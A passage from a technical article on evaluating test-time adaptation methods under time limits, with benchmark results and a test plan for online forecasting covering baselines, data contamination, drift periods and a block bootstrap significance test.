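| Tent | 97.1 ms | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

Without a time limit, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions, and ETA was the most accurate on none. In 240 timed tests, ETA was the most accurate method in 103. CMF was not the most accurate in 211 of them, and in 79 it was less accurate than the frozen model.

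The doubling rule assumes a missed batch counts as wrong. If a second, frozen model handled the missed batches, ETA's overall accuracy would be about 0.41 × 45.6% + 0.59 × 18.2% = 29.4%, close to the result for new batch statistics. Sreeram and colleagues left out such a fallback because small devices often can't run two models at once.

Another protocol discounts late answers instead of discarding them. An answer loses half its value when the total response time reaches a threshold T. With T = 50 milliseconds, the discount reduced ETA's accuracy from 48.4% to 7.2%, and that of new batch statistics from 31.7% to 28.4%. The remaining protocol sets a total time limit for adaptation and freezes the model once it is reached. With a limit of one second, five of the six gradient-based methods froze at 0.1% accuracy because their updated normalisation statistics had not had time to settle. The sixth,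 SHOT-IM, had kept the statistics from training and stayed at 32.2%.

How often the best method without a time limit loses its lead under one depends on the deadlines a researcher picks. When batches arrived only every 159.6 milliseconds, the timed and untimed rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. Each result comes from a single run with default settings. For slow streams, computing time may hardly matter. In the forecasting audit, DynaTTA took about 2,500 times as long per update as the filter bank, but still under 0.2 seconds, and ETTm1 has a new reading only every 15 minutes. The computing time would matter to a utility with a million meters.

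### A test plan

An operator should fix the settings before the test stream begins, using only earlier data. Fentazi and colleagues tried 12 versions of gradient descent on each combination of dataset and forecaster, and between 3 and 11 of them diverged in each case. Reporting only the best of the 12 in hindsight would hide the risk of divergence.

The comparison should include a well-trained frozen model and at least one naive rule, such as repeating the last value, yesterday's value or the last label. Without them, repairing a bad model can look like successful adaptation. In the audit, the same PatchTST design, when frozen, had an error on Electricity of 119.6 with one training procedure and 4.76 with another. On ETTh2, the running average of errors cut a badly trained model's error from 6.80 to 1.32, which was still worse than repeating the last value. The comparison should also include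 a linear corrector that takes little compute.

A frozen model's test score can also be too high if the model was trained on the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 large pretrained forecasters. Of 401 datasets, 94% had been used to train at least one of them, including ETTh2 and ETTm1. Scores can also be inflated when the training and test data are different series from the same period. For example, a forecaster trained on German share prices through the crash of 2020 has learned something about American prices in the same weeks. The safest test data come from after the model's training ended.

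Labels should arrive with the same delay in the test as in deployment, and a second run should use a longer delay in case the data pipeline slows down. The test should also run on the deployment hardware, because method rankings can differ between a graphics card and a small device. Data should arrive at the real rate, and the test should count missed or late predictions.

An online test should report results for periods with and without drift separately. In *Black-Mamba*, Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026) compared a frozen forecaster with two adaptive versions, one that updated continuously and one that updated only when the sum of recent surprises exceeded a threshold. On most real datasets the three performed almost equally well, and they found material concept drift in only two of these datasets, Exchange Rate and Traffic. On artificial streams with built-in drift, both adaptive versions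 clearly beat the frozen one. An average over all these tests would understate the benefit of updating during drift and make updates look useful where they made almost no difference. The tests also differed in forecast horizon, since the artificial ones used one-step forecasts, whose true values arrive immediately, and the real ones forecast 96 to 720 steps ahead.

The dates of the drift periods should come from outside knowledge, such as the day an engineer replaced a sensor, or from changes that the operator inserts. Picking the periods in which the frozen model did badly would favour adaptation, because the model did badly in some of them only by chance and would have recovered anyway.

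Finally, the operator has to check that a difference is larger than chance. Errors at neighbouring steps resemble each other, so a long stream holds less evidence than its length suggests. If the correlation between neighbouring differences in error is 0.9 and fades steadily with distance, 12,170 steps carry about as much information on the average difference as 640 independent ones. Fentazi and colleagues allow for this with a block bootstrap:

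1. At each step, subtract one model's error from the other's.
2. Build a new series of the same length from randomly chosen blocks of these differences, each block two seasonal cycles long, and take its average.
3. Repeat this 500 times, and call the difference significant if the middle 95% of the averages lie on one side of zero.

This test measures the average over the stream, not the speed of recovery. A stream with one sudden change provides only one observation of recovery time, even if it has a million examples, so a claim about recovery requires several changes.
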